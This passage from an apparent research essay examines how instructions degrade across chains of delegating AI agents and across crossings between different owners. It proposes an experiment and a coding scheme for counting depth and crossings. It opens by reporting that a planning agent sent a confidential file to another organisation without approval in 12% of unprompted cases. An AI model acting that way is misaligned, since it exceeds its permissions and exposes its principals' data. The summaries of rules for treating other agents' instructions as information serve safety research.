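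*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of ownership directly. In its experiment, a planning agent with a confidential file chose between a specialist in its own organisation and a more attractive one in another, which could receive the file only after approval. With no rule in its prompt, the planner broke this restriction in 12.0% of cases. A brief rule reduced the rate to 7.0%, and a detailed rule reduced it to zero in 384 attempts. Sun and colleagues also found that fuller wording helped. Because the specialist does nothing after receiving the file, the study measures only the planner's decision to send it to the other organisation, not what happens to an instruction afterwards.

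### How the hotel's agent should treat the agency's request

Model developers also have rules for instructions from other agents. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave and separates Claude's principals from everyone else in a conversation. Whether a person or an AI agent counts as a principal depends on their role. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but shouldn't follow them just because the email says so. If an agent passes on an approval it has no power to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved.

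The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec reaches a similar result by ranking instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who deploys the model, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool results have no authority by default, but someone with authority can tell the model to follow instructions in them.

Suppose the hotel's agent runs on Claude. The hotel deploys it, so the hotel's instructions take priority over a customer's. If the hotel set it up to serve travel agencies, the agency's agent is in the position of a user, and Claude should normally carry out its request within the hotel's rules. If the hotel set it up to bargain on the hotel's behalf, the agency's agent is the opposing party in the negotiation and isn't a principal. Ana isn't a principal in either case, unless the hotel decides otherwise. If the agency writes that she has accepted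 a non-refundable rate, the hotel's agent has only a report of her consent, so it would be sensible to confirm that she agreed before charging her card.

If the agent runs on an OpenAI model, the request's authority depends largely on how the hotel's software delivers it. The request has a user's authority if it arrives as a user's message, but if it arrives as the result of a tool call, it has none unless the hotel's instructions give it some. Ana's own words, quoted inside the agency's message, have no authority by themselves.

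Forwarding Ana's request can prevent a misunderstanding, but it can't bind the hotel. The hotel's agent may read "free cancellation" correctly and reply that the cheapest rate doesn't include it. The rules also protect Ana from instructions sent by the hotel's agent. If that agent says her assistant must pay a deposit within five minutes, the assistant should treat this as information about the offer and check it against what she allowed.

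Both documents describe intended behaviour, but actual behaviour may differ. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models made mistakes even when the prompt stated whose instructions took priority.

### An experiment that would separate depth from crossings

None of these studies varies depth and ownership separately.

| Study | What it varies | Did agents sub-delegate? |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | Rounds of rewriting, languages, models | No, models only rewrote a text |
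| Zeng | Rewrites, format, model | No, agents relayed a brief in a fixed order |
| Sun and colleagues | Kind of handoff, with steps and wording changed together | No, one response simulated the steps |
| Liu | What each successor and note-writer can read | No, agents took turns at the same game |
| Kim and colleagues | Team organisation, model, task | Not tested, chain length was not varied |
| Yang and colleagues | Number of users and conflicts between them | No, there was one agent |
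| Bansal and colleagues | Market conditions, models | No, agents had no action for it |
| X | Rules, enforcement, appeal of the outside specialist | No, the recipient never acted |

The reimbursement experiment by Donno and colleagues had several handoffs between different parties along a fixed path, but it tested what each party could verify, not whether an agent misread anything.

A two-by-two experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would give the same booking to four kinds of chain:

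| | No crossing | One crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One handoff | Assistant to reservation agent, both owned by a tour operator | Assistant to an independent hotel's agent |
| Three handoffs | Ben's chain, all owned by the tour operator | The same chain, except that an independent hotel owns the last agent |

In both chains that cross between owners, the crossing comes at the last handoff, so adding handoffs doesn't also add crossings. Every agent should run on the same model, because otherwise errors from a weak model at the hotel could be mistaken for an effect of ownership. The request, tools, room prices and limits on message length should stay the same too. Each agent in the middle should have some work to do and decide for itself what to write to the next agent, or the experiment would only repeat Zeng's.

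In a laboratory, the researchers own all the agents, so they have to simulate separate owners. They could tell the last agent that it works for a hotel that earns more from non-refundable rooms, and stop the other agents from reading its records. Another version, in which the hotel earns the same from every room, would show whether passing instructions to a different owner's agent matters when there is no conflict of interest.

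The researchers should save every message and record whether free cancellation is still a requirement, has become a preference or has disappeared. They should also check the final booking, but not rely on it alone, since Sun and colleagues found that a good outcome can hide a damaged message. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf, has a suitable standard for success. The agent must reach an agreement if the person's limits allow one and refuse otherwise, without exceeding its authority or revealing that person's secrets.

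Let L(d, k) be the share of bookings that break one of the customer's limits in chains with d handoffs and k crossings. The effect of depth under one owner is L(3, 0) − L(1, 0), and the effect of a crossing in a short chain is L(1, 1) − L(1, 0). The experiment can also show whether a crossing does more harm in a longer chain:

[L(3, 1) − L(3, 0)] − [L(1, 1) − L(1, 0)]

Suppose the failure rate without a crossing between owners is 2% for one handoff and 8% for three, and a crossing raises the one-handoff rate to 6%. If the three-handoff rate with a crossing is 12%, the crossing adds 4 percentage points in both chains, so depth and crossings contribute to failures separately. If that rate is 20%, the crossing adds 12 points in the long chain but only 4 in the short one, so considering only the number of handoffs or only the number of crossings would understate the risk.

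Detecting a difference between failure rates of 8% and 12% would take about 880 bookings of each kind, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. The total would be about 3,500, fewer than the 5,280 runs in X's study. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with Ana's original words attached to every message. If that lowered the failure rate for three handoffs to the rate for one, knowing whether each agent receives the original request would be more useful than knowing how many agents handle the task.

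## Can depth and crossings be counted consistently?

Researchers who build a chain for an experiment know its depth and crossings. A *coder*, someone who classifies a real system, has to work both out from documents or logs, and two careful coders can disagree. For example, a coder who knows that an agent handles the hotel's reservations would count three handoffs and two crossings in Ana's booking. A coder who thinks the hotel's service is ordinary software would count two handoffs and one crossing.

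### When a tool turns out to be an agent

Suppose the hotel offers its agent as an MCP tool called "reserve_room". The agency's agent sends the dates and a price limit and receives a confirmation, exactly as it would if a simple program had made the reservation. Qian and colleagues point out that MCP does not cover how agents learn of each other's existence, so the agency can't tell from its logs whether an agent or a simple program made the reservation, and only the hotel can say which it was.

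Recording "unknown" whenever a tool might hide an agent would make the category nearly useless, because many agents can connect to outside tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of 30 prominent agent products supported MCP. A lower bound, such as "at least two handoffs", would be more informative and could be raised if the hotel reveals that it uses an agent.

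A coder can also mistake an agent for a person, just as a firm can when a customer sends her own agent. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes Pactum's agents, which negotiate with Walmart's suppliers. The suppliers currently negotiate through people, but if one of them had an agent take the orders, the chain would gain a handoff and a crossing without Walmart changing anything, and Walmart might not notice. In the Index, 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI, and six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

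### Which company counts as the owner

The agency may write its agent's instructions, use another company's model and rent computers from a third company, but this is still one agent with one owner. Otsuka and colleagues give separate identities to the model, the agent (a particular configuration of instructions and tools) and the process running on a computer. Ownership belongs with the configuration. Reid and colleagues similarly treat a company and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so sending text to the vendor's model is not a crossing.

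It is sometimes less clear who deploys the agent. With HubSpot's Breeze, a business fills in templates on HubSpot's platform, and Staufer and colleagues say that neither company fully controls or sees what the other contributes. The choice of owner often doesn't change the count. If a coder names the supplier of Ana's assistant as the owner of both her agents, her booking still has two crossings. But if the same supplier also provides the agency's agent, and the coder names it as that agent's owner too, only the crossing to the hotel remains. Coders therefore need a rule that the owner is the customer who sets the agent to work, not the supplier.

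Subsidiaries raise a similar problem. Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" to be a whole business, a division or a team. If one subsidiary of a hotel group takes bookings and another takes payments, a handoff between their agents counts as a crossing if the owner is defined as the legal entity, but not if it is defined as the parent company. The legal entity is more useful for working out who owes whom money, and the parent company for finding someone who can stop both agents. The Index records both for each product's developer, and a coder could do the same for owners.

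A contractor counts as an agent's owner if the contractor controls the agent's instructions. This includes a company that uses its own agent to read bills for several insurers, but not a technician who maintains an insurer's agent on the insurer's orders.

### Branches, loops and returns

Suppose Ana's assistant delegates the hotel booking to a travel agency's agent, the flights to an airline's and the car to a rental firm's. Each path has one crossing, but there are three in total, so a coder could reasonably record either one or three. The longest path also may not be the one with the most crossings. For example, a claim might pass through four of an insurer's own agents, while the first also asks a translation company's agent to read a letter. "Depth three, one crossing" would be correct, but a reader might assume that the crossing was on the longest path.

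As with SPKI permissions, a limit on depth does little to limit the number of agents. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, lets its owner set a maximum depth for sub-agents. By default, each agent may have five active sub-agents, so a maximum depth of two allows 30 active sub-agents in total.

Depth is hard to count when an agent appears in a chain more than once. The hotel's agent delegates a new task if it asks the agency's agent to find Ana a taxi, but not if it asks when she will arrive, because that question is about a job already under way. The taxi request creates a loop in a graph with one point per agent, so the graph has no longest path. The coder can avoid this by drawing a new point each time an agent receives a task. Ana's chain then becomes assistant, search sub-agent, agency, hotel, agency, with a depth of four and three crossings.

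Coders may still disagree about what counts as a new task. A writing agent might send ten drafts to a reviewing agent, which returns the first nine for changes. The depth is 19 if each handoff counts as a new task, but one if they are all part of the same review. Treating corrections as part of the original task seems closer to what depth is meant to measure, since they don't move the work any further from the agent that first requested it.

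A path with m different owners has at least m − 1 crossings. It has more if it returns to an owner it has already left, because the return adds a crossing but no new owner. A coder who counts owners and subtracts one will undercount the crossings on such a path.

### Depth that changes between runs

Many agents decide during a task whether to delegate. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to its coding assistant, suggests using sub-agents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. The same product may therefore have a delegation depth of zero when it corrects a spelling mistake and one or more when it reorganises a large program.

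The maximum depth can also change. According to a guide by Kno2gether, the head of Claude Code announced on 9 June 2026 that sub-agents could create their own sub-agents, up to a depth of five, while Anthropic's official documentation still described sub-agents as unable to create others. If that is right, two people who classified the product that day could have recorded maximum depths of one and five, each with a source from Anthropic. The guide is second-hand, but the problem it describes is a good reason to record a date and version number with any maximum.

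### Five ways to record the result

| What the coder records | What it shows | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is any crossing | Whether a second owner is involved | How many crossings there are, and where |
| Exact counts | What happened in one run | How much other runs differ |
| The maximum the design permits | How long a chain could become | How long chains usually are |
| The range observed in logs | What happened over a period | Chains that didn't occur, and agents hidden behind tools |
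| "Unknown" | That evidence is missing | Any way to compare the system with others |

A yes-or-no mark for whether a task crosses between owners works in most of the hard cases. Ana's booking gets a yes whether the coder counts along one path or across all branches, and whether or not a reply counts as a new task. The mark fails when the coder doesn't know who owns an agent or whether a tool contains one, but those problems also affect exact counts.

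A design maximum is useful to someone who must approve a system before it runs, but it may be far above normal use, and some systems have no fixed maximum. Logs are better evidence of normal use, but a short log can miss rare events. If 3% of a system's runs crossed between owners, 100 independent runs would still have about a 5% chance of including no crossings. A report of no crossings is therefore more useful if it gives the number of runs.

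"Unknown" also needs a precise meaning. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they find no public information, "None" when they can confirm a feature is absent, and "Not applicable" when the question doesn't apply to the product. Without these distinctions, a company that publishes nothing about its handoffs could look the same as a company whose agent can't delegate.

### What outsiders can see

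The Index recorded 45 fields for each product as of 31 December 2025, making 1,350 entries. It found no public information for 227 of them, mostly about safety and how agents interact with other systems. One field covers standards such as A2A, which six products supported, all of them platforms for businesses. No field covers delegation depth or ownership crossings.

The researchers used public material and did not test how the agents behaved. They invited the companies to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. Users can sometimes see more than the public, since ten products gave them detailed records of each action and another six gave summaries. Even a detailed record may stop where an outside company's agent takes over.

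Source code can show how a system delegates, but 23 of the 30 products were fully closed. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, including how they organise work between several agents. It includes Claude Code, using a copy of the source that had circulated, while a similar study by Rombaut excluded it because Anthropic had not published the source. Outsiders' conclusions about what is typical can therefore depend on whose code they are able or willing to read.

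Public documents also support only some kinds of claim. Zhu and Cai note that a technical specification shows which messages a system may exchange, but not whether products follow it or whether the agents are competent.

### A coding scheme and five examples

These rules illustrate how a scheme could handle the hard cases. They are not an existing standard.

1. Count a handoff when one agent gives another a new task. Don't count answers, questions or corrections that belong to a task already under way.
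2. Count a sub-agent as a separate agent if it has its own context, even if it uses the same model.
3. Count an outside tool as an agent only if its provider says it is one. Otherwise, write "at least" before the count.
4. Name as owner the person or legal entity that deploys the agent for its own purposes. Record any common parent company separately, and ignore suppliers of models and computers.
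5. Take the depth from the longest path and the crossings from the path with the most. If an agent receives a second task, count it again.
6. Record the design maximum with its version, and the observed range with the number of runs.
7. Write "unknown" where the documents are silent, and "none" only where they rule something out. For simulations and invented scenarios, use the owners and handoffs described.

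The table applies the rules to two products, two experiments and an invented scenario.

| System or scenario | Any crossing? | Most crossings on a path | Maximum depth | Observed depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None among its own sub-agents, otherwise unknown | Unknown | At least 1 | Unknown |
| OpenClaw | None among its own sub-agents, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Set by the owner | Unknown |
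| Reimbursement claim between a patient, a hospital and an insurer | Yes | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Magentic Marketplace | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two companies' agents drafting a contract | None | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, describes sub-agents as "separate agent instances", so Claude Code's sub-agents count as agents under the second rule. They have the same owner as the main agent, and the built-in ones inherit its permission rules, according to Anthropic. The table lists the maximum depth as "at least 1" because the limit of five comes from the Kno2gether guide. Claude Code can also use outside tools through MCP, so the table doesn't rule out crossings.

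OpenClaw's owner could probably fill in more of the row than an outsider, because the software records each sub-agent's role at creation. The owner can also change the maximum depth while sessions are open, and existing agents then gain or lose the ability to create others. An entry for OpenClaw therefore has to describe a particular installation at a particular time.

In the reimbursement claim experiment by Donno and colleagues, the depth depends on whether the client is an agent. If it is, the number of crossings also depends on whether the patient owns it. Coders could reasonably disagree about both numbers while agreeing that the claim crosses between owners. In Magentic Marketplace, a business's agent can't pass an order on, so neither number is in doubt.

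In the contract scenario from Qian and colleagues, legal agents for two companies write parts of the same contract, and neither company may overwrite the other's text. Neither agent gives the other a task, so the scenario has no handoffs and no crossings, the same counts as a single agent working alone. A separate column listing the owners would distinguish the two cases and also help with chains that return to an earlier owner.

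None of the five is a working product that passes tasks between different companies' agents. Reid and colleagues describe commercial systems that come close. For example, HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for companies such as DHL, but the carriers they negotiate with are still largely human.

### How well coders agree on similar questions

Studies of agreement in this field test other labels, so they give only indirect evidence about depth and crossings. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

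κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), two reviewers separately sorted 262 papers about testing AI agents by main subject. They agreed on 226 (86.3%), for a kappa of 0.81. When the first reviewer classified 85 of the papers again at least a week later, 12 classifications changed, six of them at the boundary between behaviour and safety. Coders with written rules can therefore agree well on broad categories, though unclear boundaries can make even one person inconsistent.

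Agreement tends to fall as labels become finer. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three language models labelled what coding agents did at each step. All three gave the same action and sub-action for 330 of 523 matched passages (63%), and they agreed more often on the broad action alone. This somewhat supports the yes-or-no mark, although models may not make the same mistakes as people. Some judgements are hard even for experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled failures in teams of agents, and their agreement on one label was only 0.40, measured with a version of kappa for more than two coders.

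The way disagreements are weighted can change the measured agreement considerably. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven methods of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.74 when larger ones counted for more. Weighting by size suits depth, because recording four handoffs instead of three is a small mistake. It suits crossings less well, because the difference between zero and one determines whether a second owner is involved.

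The Index had discrepancies in only 37 of its 1,350 entries, but the second annotator reviewed the first one's work instead of starting from a blank form, which makes agreement easier. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) checked 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that some reported no recognised measure of agreement and others used one that didn't suit their data.

To test the scheme above, two people should code the same systems from the same documents without seeing each other's answers. The sample should include many systems that cross between owners. If only a few of 100 systems did, the coders might agree that 95 have no crossing and one has a crossing, and disagree about the other four, with each coder marking two of them as crossings. They would agree on 96% of the systems, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.31, because two people who each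 answer "no" 97% of the time would agree about 94% of the time by chance.
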